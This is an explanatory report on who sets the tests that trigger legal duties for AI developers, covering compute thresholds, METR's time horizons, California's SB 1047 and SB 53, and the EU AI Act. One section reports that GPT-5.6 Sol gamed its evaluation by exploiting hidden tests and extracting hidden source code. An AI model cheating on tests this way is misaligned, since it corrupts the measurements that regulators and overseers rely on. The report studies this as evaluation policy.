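# Who specifies the tests that trigger legal duties for AI developers: legislature, regulator, standards body or developer

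## What does it mean to specify a test that triggers legal duties?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no single use that a lawmaker could regulate. The same model drafts letters, writes software and may help someone break into a computer network. Some laws and company policies therefore base duties on what a model can do. Once it is capable enough in a dangerous field, its developer has to tighten security, report to a regulator or hold back the release. Finding out whether a model is that capable usually requires a test. A *trigger evaluation* is a test of an AI model whose result decides whether a legal or policy duty applies. Specifying one means settling everything that can change the result.

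Lawmakers have reason not to put the same duties on every model, because the duties are expensive and most models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. As Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, regulators in other fields also begin with a simple filter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, a number that is easier to measure than an AI model's capabilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the ecological risk more thoroughly only if it does.

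### Two kinds of trigger and two kinds of threshold

An *entry trigger* is a criterion that brings a model or developer under a set of rules. For example, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a *model with systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Providers of models in this category have the heaviest duties that the Act sets for general-purpose models. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model does not belong in this category.

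An *escalation trigger* calls for stronger safeguards, review or delay for a model that the rules already cover. Many of these triggers are in developers' *safety frameworks*, policies that name dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards that follow. According to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework and applied its strongest safeguards so far.

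The EU's figure is a *compute threshold*, a trigger set as the amount of computation used in training. Anyone with the records can calculate that amount. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 of them a week. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it. The total is a less reliable measure of danger. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. Changes made after the main training run can also improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in computation would.

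A *capability threshold* is a trigger defined by what a model can do, as measured by tests. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a threshold is much more closely tied to the harm than a compute threshold is. However, checking it requires a working model and testers who know how to elicit its best performance, whereas a developer can check a compute threshold with a calculation.

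Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute first, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then capability thresholds, to decide which safeguards those models need. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. The Frontier Model Forum also regards compute as at best a first filter, but it cites their paper, so its agreement adds little independent support. Compute does not have to come first, however. The EU Act also allows the Commission to bring a model into scope because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute.

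### The decisions inside one test

At least eight decisions go into a capability threshold, even if it sounds like a single number, and they are easiest to see in a real test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the *50% time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, times them, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several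 times faster than people.

| Decision | What someone must settle | METR's choice for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which ability, in which field | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Tasks | Which problems stand for that ability | Over a hundred self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | Software that supplies tools, adjusted on a small separate set of tasks; six runs per task |
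| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how successes become one number | Automatic grading, human review of suspected cheating, a fitted curve |
| Threshold | The score at which the duty starts | None: the horizon is a measurement |
| Who runs it | Whose staff carry out the test, and with what access | METR |
| Who interprets it | Who says what the score means for risk | METR, in its published reports |
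| Who updates it | Who replaces tasks and methods that have gone out of date | METR |

The choice of capability comes first and can matter more than all the others. In a January 2026 note on the limits of METR's time-horizon method, a METR researcher reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work (METR, 2026). If a statute referred only to "autonomous capability", whoever chose the kind of work to test could change the result by that much. The gap between kinds of work has persisted. When METR released a new version of the measure in November 2026, it asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check.

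Changing the tasks in a test changes the score even when the model stays the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a revised set of tasks and recomputed its earlier results. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If a law had set its threshold just above GPT-5's old score, the revision would have made the law apply to GPT-5.

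*Elicitation* is the effort made during a test to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe models that fail dramatically because the tester's prompt format differs from the one used in training. Weak elicitation lowers the score, so a developer who wants to stay below a threshold has a reason not to try very hard. The result also depends on whether the model's refusals are switched on during the test. A test with refusals on measures what an ordinary customer can get out of the model, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what someone who stole the model or bypassed the refusals could get.

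The scoring rule includes some statistical choices that few legislators would think to ask about. When several people complete the same task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean. The ordinary average would raise the human times by about 25%, according to the researcher's note for METR. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A threshold in hours is therefore a poor guide to how much a model still has to improve to reach it.

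Setting the threshold means choosing both a number and a way to treat uncertainty. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible values given the data) from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A law with a 5-hour threshold would have to specify whether to use the central estimate or one end of the range.

Different bodies can make different decisions about a test. In the EU, the legislature wrote the 10²⁵ figure, the Commission may amend it, and the provider has to evaluate its own model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Industry and independent experts helped draft a *code of practice*, which adds detail and which providers may follow to show compliance. El Filali and Bedar see a similar pattern in American guidance, where public bodies call for evaluation and leave the methods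 largely to industry. The developer, who picks the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring rule, then has at least as much influence on the outcome as the legislature, which may believe that it controls the trigger because it chose the threshold.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one of these decisions mattered far more than the rest. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment, or used strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In some runs Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

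METR could have treated those runs in three ways. Suppose a law imposed duties once a model reached a 50% time horizon of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Covered at 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the runs | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

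The model, tasks and runs are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone decides whether the law applies. For scale, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks.

The confidence intervals create a further problem for the invented law, because whether it covers Sol also depends on which end of the interval it uses. In the first row, which counts cheating as failure, the interval runs up to 40 hours, so a cautious law that covered any model whose upper end passed 24 hours would cover Sol. In the second row the interval starts at 13 hours, so a law that required near-certainty that a model passed 24 hours would not.

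METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and it had already warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. The 24-hour threshold in the example is therefore beyond what the test could measure well, however METR treated cheating.

There is a case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure suits a test of whether a model can do the work as set, which is what an employer would want to know. But a model that finds its way into hidden source code has also shown a skill, and that skill is close to what a law about hacking is meant to address. If legal duties depend on the score, the standard rule has an odd effect, because a model that cheats more, and is caught more often, gets a lower score and its developer gets lighter duties. METR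 adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also influence how often models cheat, so the scoring rule is hard to separate from the elicitation.

Interpreting the results was also a separate decision. METR had no reliable score but still concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement, and another body with the same evidence could have called for more tests. The test was also not wholly independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

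The November 2026 version adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, Newsroom America reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update for METR, write in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". A statute that had named the June version would now refer to a test that its makers have replaced.

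### Two kinds of error

Lawyers call a trigger *underinclusive* if it misses dangerous models and *overinclusive* if it burdens harmless ones. A compute threshold can be both at once. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it may leave out small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models whose capabilities are benign.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the hypothetical law started at 10 hours instead of 24, it would cover Sol under all three scoring rules, but it would probably also cover Claude Opus 4.6, whether or not that model is dangerous. Only a better test would reduce both errors, and the Sol case suggests that such a test can be far off at the top of the range, where the law's outcome matters most.

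When a trigger misses a dangerous model, the public bears the risk, and some of the harm may be impossible to undo. The developer bears the burden if a trigger wrongly covers a harmless model, as does the regulator, whose staff spend time on it. The size of that burden depends on the kind of trigger. A mistaken entry trigger may require little more than a notification and some extra testing, while a mistaken escalation trigger could delay a product for months. To reduce this burden, Heim and Koessler suggest imposing precautionary safeguards early and allowing the developer to drop them if later evaluation shows that the model does not need them.

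### Who could specify the test

A legislature can write the criterion into the statute, as the EU did with its compute threshold. Elected members then choose the measure and the number, and changing either requires a new law unless the statute gives that power to someone else.

A statute can state only the aim, for instance that duties apply to models able to give serious help with a cyberattack, and leave a regulator to define and revise the test. The regulator may draw on a government testing centre such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Commerce Department's CAISI, which in 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

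Standards bodies have expert committees that agree on technical methods in areas such as steel strength and payment card security. A law can set a duty and rely on a standard for the test method. In the EU, a *harmonised standard* is written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

Developers can also choose the tests and thresholds themselves, in their safety frameworks, while outsiders review the choice or the results. The reviewer may be a nonprofit that works by agreement with the company, as METR did with OpenAI. It may also be an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that a government licenses to audit AI developers.

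## Can a legislature write the test into the law?

A legislature can set the trigger itself by writing a numerical threshold into the statute, describing a dangerous ability in words, or naming a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring AI models). American lawmakers have mostly chosen numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in 2026, uses the same definition.

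President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a verbal standard. It covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. None of these measures names a benchmark. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came closest by referring to "commonly used" benchmarks, but it didn't list any.

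### What a statute gains, and what it lacks

Passing a statute is slow and politically difficult, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that putting a definition in a statute gives it democratic legitimacy and some protection in court. A company can challenge an agency's definition on the ground that Congress never gave the agency the power to write it. It cannot make that complaint about a definition Congress wrote, although it could still argue that the statute is unconstitutional.

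As Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a compute threshold also gives companies advance notice, because a company can work out from its training plans whether the law will apply. Words like "serious risk" have the same democratic authority but give much less notice. They may stay relevant longer than a number, but someone has to decide what they cover. If the statute gives no agency that job, the developer decides first and a court may decide later. A named benchmark would produce a number, but only once the model existed. The statute would also have to fix the elicitation method and the scoring rule, and the scoring rule alone decided the outcome in the GPT-5.6 Sol example.

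Legislators usually have less technical knowledge than a specialist agency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had little information to work with when it wrote *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill for members before a vote. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned an existing model (gave it further training) would become responsible for it only after using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations). The committee compared this threshold with leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee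 a model's safety across so wide a range of later changes, and it proposed that an agency revise the bill's compute figures from 2027.

Errors also occur in the basic units. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the threshold in SB 1047 as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, which is a speed, although the bill correctly used a total number of operations.

### The changing definition in SB 1047

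State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition of a covered model determined who would have these duties, and it changed several times in seven months.

The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model "in 2024", on benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models".

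The second criterion worked as a compute threshold that would fall without any new law. If better training methods made each operation four times as productive, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match the 2024 reference, and the bill would cover it. This depended on the words "in 2024". According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the phrase had stayed in an earlier draft by mistake and Wiener had agreed to remove it. It was still there when the Senate voted. Without it, the comparison would probably have been with a 10²⁶ FLOP model of the current year. That model would improve as methods did, so the clause would have covered only models that were unusually efficient for their time.

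The wording left developers much to decide. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, so the 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024 was hypothetical and had no scores. A developer would have had to guess how it would perform and choose the benchmarks for the comparison. Because some duties began before training, the developer would also have had to predict its own model's performance. The comparison would have become harder with time, because a benchmark that became common in 2028 would have no results for a 2024 model unless someone had kept one running.

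The bill also once let developers use benchmarks to avoid its heavier duties. Under a provision shown as deleted in the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could claim an exemption before training by determining that its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than, for instance, a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". A developer that got this wrong in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

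The June text dropped the performance criterion and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Some stakeholders had argued that the bill would stifle innovation. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the change "The Big Flip" and thought that it severely weakened the bill. The performance criterion would have covered more models as training became more efficient. Under the June text, a model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, so falling chip prices could remove a 10²⁶ FLOP model from coverage by bringing its cost below $100 million.

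Further amendments let an agency revise the compute figure starting in 2027. The Assembly committee reasoned that a 10²⁵ FLOP model might one day be able to cause catastrophic harm, or that 10²⁶ FLOP models might prove harmless and pointless reviews of them might overwhelm the regulator. Only the Legislature could change the cost floor.

| Who decides | Senate text, May 2024 | Final text, vetoed September 2024 |
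|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 10²⁶ FLOP, and the performance of a 2024 model as the reference level | 10²⁶ FLOP until 2027, and the $100 million floor |
| Agency | Nothing in the definition | The compute figure from 2027 |
| Developer | Which benchmarks are "commonly used", and what performance to expect | What the compute costs at average cloud prices |
| Court | Whether the expectation was reasonable | Whether the cost estimate was reasonable |

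The final wording left developers and courts a much narrower question, because cloud prices are easier to establish than the likely performance of an untrained model. Under the May text, a judge would probably have ruled on a developer's choice of benchmarks only after the state's Attorney General had sued, when the model might already be in use. An agency could have tried to settle the matter earlier by publishing a new compute figure each year. However, *Legal Considerations* warns that if a federal statute used the May wording without expressly authorising such updates, companies could challenge them.

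Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, and he wanted rules that kept pace with the technology. The clause the Assembly had removed would have only partly met this objection, because it relied on general performance, and a small model built only to design pathogens could score badly on general benchmarks.

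### How quickly a fixed test ages

Hard benchmarks now lose their value within a year or two. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most difficult part of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score rose from about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch declared it saturated. The two scores come from different problem sets, because Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a new set of 43. The correction may explain some of the rise but cannot plausibly explain most of it.

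OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, in August 2024 as a human-checked version of an older benchmark. About 18 months later, in February 2026, it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Another audit in 2026 discredited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

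If a statute had imposed duties at a certain score on SWE-bench Verified, training on the problems would have inflated some scores and subjected models to duties they did not warrant, while faulty tests would have lowered other scores and left capable models exempt. Even after OpenAI published the audit revealing these flaws, the statutory score would have remained binding until the legislature amended it. Saturation is less damaging for an entry trigger, because a model that solves almost every Tier 4 problem plainly has the ability in question. But a saturated benchmark can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, so it cannot support a higher escalation trigger.

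A compute threshold avoids leaked questions and faulty answer keys, but the measure can still become obsolete. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. MTOPS then became obsolete as a measure, and for several years the controls were, according to *Legal Considerations*, "ineffective at best". The controls were regulations, which an administration can usually revise more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

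The MTOPS case involved two problems, an outdated number and an outdated unit, and a power to revise the number solves only the first. SB 1047 would have given its agency only that power. The working group that Newsom set up after his veto recommended mechanisms to update the numbers and also "to change the metrics altogether". Training compute could also become outdated as a measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after the veto, acknowledges that models such as OpenAI's o1 may gain much of their ability in ways that ordinary training compute does not capture. Like Heim and Koessler, it still supports compute as a first filter, because testing every new model would be too expensive for start-ups. It also calls a clause covering models with "similar capabilities" a "bit of a fudge", but says that an industry moving this fast sometimes needs one.

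Legislatures can be slow compared with these changes. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), almost 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced. That is longer than either Tier 4 or SWE-bench Verified lasted. A bill that changed one number in an existing law could pass much faster, but nothing guarantees that anyone will introduce one.

### Ways to keep the text current

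A legislature can attach a sunset clause to the test, which makes it expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces them to reconsider the test, but if they cannot agree, it lapses and dangerous models go uncovered. The Great American AI Act instead applies a sunset to its ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which would end after three years.

A statutory placeholder is an initial trigger that the legislature sets and that applies until an agency replaces it. It has a safer default because if the agency does nothing, the old rule still applies, which is usually better than having none. Executive Order 14110 took this approach, setting an initial figure of 10²⁶ FLOP and giving the Commerce Department broad freedom to choose the technical conditions that would replace it. The final SB 1047 was similar, but it let the agency change only the compute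 figures and kept the original ones in force if the agency missed the 2027 deadline. A placeholder does require the legislature to delegate some of its power, and that delegation can be politically hard to keep in a bill.

SB 53 shows how hard it is to keep a test up to date once it is written into law. Earlier versions would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly committee lists the removal of that power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the exclusion of models below the compute threshold. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider federal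 and international standards. It then reports to the Legislature on whether and how to update the definitions, and may propose criteria based on capabilities instead of compute or revenue.

The department's advice is not binding. The National Law Review infers from the annual review that the law's scope "will likely evolve over time", but the definitions stay as they are until the Legislature passes an amendment. Through the review, the department will regularly tell lawmakers when a definition is out of date and must explain why. This does not shorten the delay before lawmakers act. The federal draft would require similar annual recommendations from CAISI by 2028, and would also let the Commerce Department write rules to implement the law.

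The California review also doesn't cover the capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. The three definitions it covers determine which companies are subject to SB 53 and which of them have its heaviest duties. Large developers set the thresholds themselves, in the safety frameworks they must publish.

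## Who decides in the European Union?

California's lawmakers will hear every year whether their definitions are out of date, but changing one takes a new law. The European Union gave its executive, the European Commission, much more freedom. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, sets one compute threshold for identifying the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission can change that threshold, add other measures, and classify an individual model by its own decision. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does the daily work. Once a model is classified, most decisions about tests are made by its *provider*, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market.

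### Two ways into the category

Under Article 51, a model counts as a model with systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, is that the model has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under the Act's definition, a model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

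The first condition is a capability threshold, but Article 51 names no benchmark, passing score or elicitation method. The threshold also moves, because the EU compares a model with whichever models are most advanced at the time, so a capability that qualifies this year may fall short in two years. One version of California's SB 1047 instead compared new models with a model from 2024. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with some quantitative and qualitative criteria. They contain no exhaustive method for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), coordinated a pool of experts who proposed ways to classify models, including a way to score their capabilities.

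The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption can trigger legal duties when the capability test can't yet be applied. Suppose a company approves a training run in March that will use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and finish in July. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, the two weeks for notifying the European Commission can start as soon as the provider learns that its model will meet the capability condition. The company's deadline would fall in the spring, before anyone could test the finished model.

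The duty to notify also applies below 10²⁵ FLOP if a model has high-impact capabilities. Providers of smaller models must judge for themselves whether their models have such capabilities, without a set benchmark. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out.

### Arguing for an exception

A provider seeking an exception submits its arguments with its notification. It must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

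Article 52 does not specify what evidence is sufficient. A company whose expensive training run went badly might submit benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. It would have chosen the benchmarks, the prompts and the number of attempts, and weak elicitation would help its case. The Commission makes the final decision, but on evidence that the provider has selected.

### Designation by the Commission

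The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that the Act's scientific panel can send under Article 90. The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel cannot classify a model itself. Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate a model after an alert, so the Commission can decline.

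The criteria for designation are in Annex XIII of the Act. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the text, reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles) that gives examples of these criteria, including the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy, and the tools the model can use. The recital calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so no fixed score decides designation. A model could be designated while another with identical test results is not, because the first has many more users.

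Autonomy may become the most important criterion for designation. The European Commission has stated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A company that builds an agent on a model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore knows that the agent's tools may matter, but not how much autonomy would lead to designation.

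A designated provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. This suits a model that has lost most of its users, but it is a poor way to correct a designation that was wrong from the start, because a flaw in the original test did not arise later. A court could still review the decision.

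### Changing the figure or the measure

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by *delegated act*, a measure that changes or adds to limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within a fixed period. The Commission may update the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way.

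The Commission's power over the thresholds is wider than the one SB 1047 would have given a California agency, because it extends to benchmarks. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether or only change the figure and add other measures, because Article 51 refers to amending the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number. A provider might one day bring this question to court.

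The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but they can justify changes in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a model reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computation lets many more companies pass it, which is a reason to raise it if the category is meant only for the leading models. The choice depends on whether the threshold should track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models, and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the latter.

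### Who chooses the tests after classification

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The article does not set a required score for any of these duties.

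The code of practice fills in much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, calls for each provider to write a safety framework. The provider defines tiers for each risk, and these tiers are the EU's main escalation triggers. The provider also chooses the evaluations that show which tier a model has reached and brings in outside evaluators. The AI Office reviews the result.

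For example, two providers could both define their upper cyber tier as the ability to break into a company network without human help, but test for it differently. One might use 50 simulated networks with no defenders, and the other ten networks where security staff respond to the attack. If both set the threshold at half the networks, the same model could reach the tier at the first company and miss it at the second. The AI Office can question either choice, but nothing in Articles 51, 52 or 92 requires providers to wait for its approval before releasing a model.

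The code also covers how a provider organises its staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the code's Commitment 8, explains that providers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the allocation in their frameworks and give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. The study adds a detailed checklist because it found that this part of the code most needed clarification. Better internal organisation may produce more careful tests, but the people responsible still report to the company's management.

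The table sets out who holds the main decisions at the two stages.

| Decision | Entering the category | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Legislature, in general words; Commission for designations | Provider, within the risks that the Act and the code cover |
| Tasks, elicitation and scoring | Not needed for compute; otherwise the provider or the Commission, case by case | Provider, with outside evaluators |
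| Threshold | Legislature set 10²⁵ FLOP; Commission may amend it | Provider, through its risk tiers |
| Who runs it | Provider calculates its own compute | Provider and outside evaluators; AI Office if it opens its own evaluation |
| Who interprets it | Commission | Provider first, then the AI Office |
| Who updates it | Commission, by delegated act | Provider, through its framework |

### Providers that do not sign the code

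The code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies to every provider in the category. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, says companies can sign or comply with the three chapters another way. A company that does not sign must provide its own evidence that its methods are adequate, and the Commission judges them. It can choose its methods but cannot rely on a document the regulator already knows. A company that signs can still break the law.

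Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. During the first year, before the AI Office could impose fines, it worked closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, according to EUbusiness. This gave signatories an advantage, because they could learn what the AI Office expected before enforcement began.

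In July 2026, EU lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended several parts of the AI Act, to change how the code is supervised. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses whether the codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of their adequacy. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European AI Board, which consists of member-state representatives. The new paragraph includes no power to make a code binding on companies that did not sign it. The Commission can therefore judge the whole code inadequate, but it would still address each company's tiers through dialogue or enforcement.

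### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission still treats technical dialogue with providers as its first step and uses its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

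Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting the Board, evaluate a model itself on either of two grounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* lists these as insufficient information from the provider about its compliance, or a need to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. For an escalation trigger, this power is the strongest check in the Act, because the Office can replace the provider's tasks and elicitation with its own.

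*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for such evaluations. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), its source code, the systems that host it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may also require the provider to turn off logging, which would otherwise show the provider what the testers asked.

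When the Commission appoints an expert to test a model, the regulation also requires it to consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with this or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible, since a strict ban would exclude many of the people who have tested the strongest models. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to weigh that relationship before appointing METR. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

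The regulation leaves the tasks, the scoring rule and the passing mark to the Commission, which decides them for each evaluation. If the Commission provisionally finds an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the evidence, with protection for business secrets.

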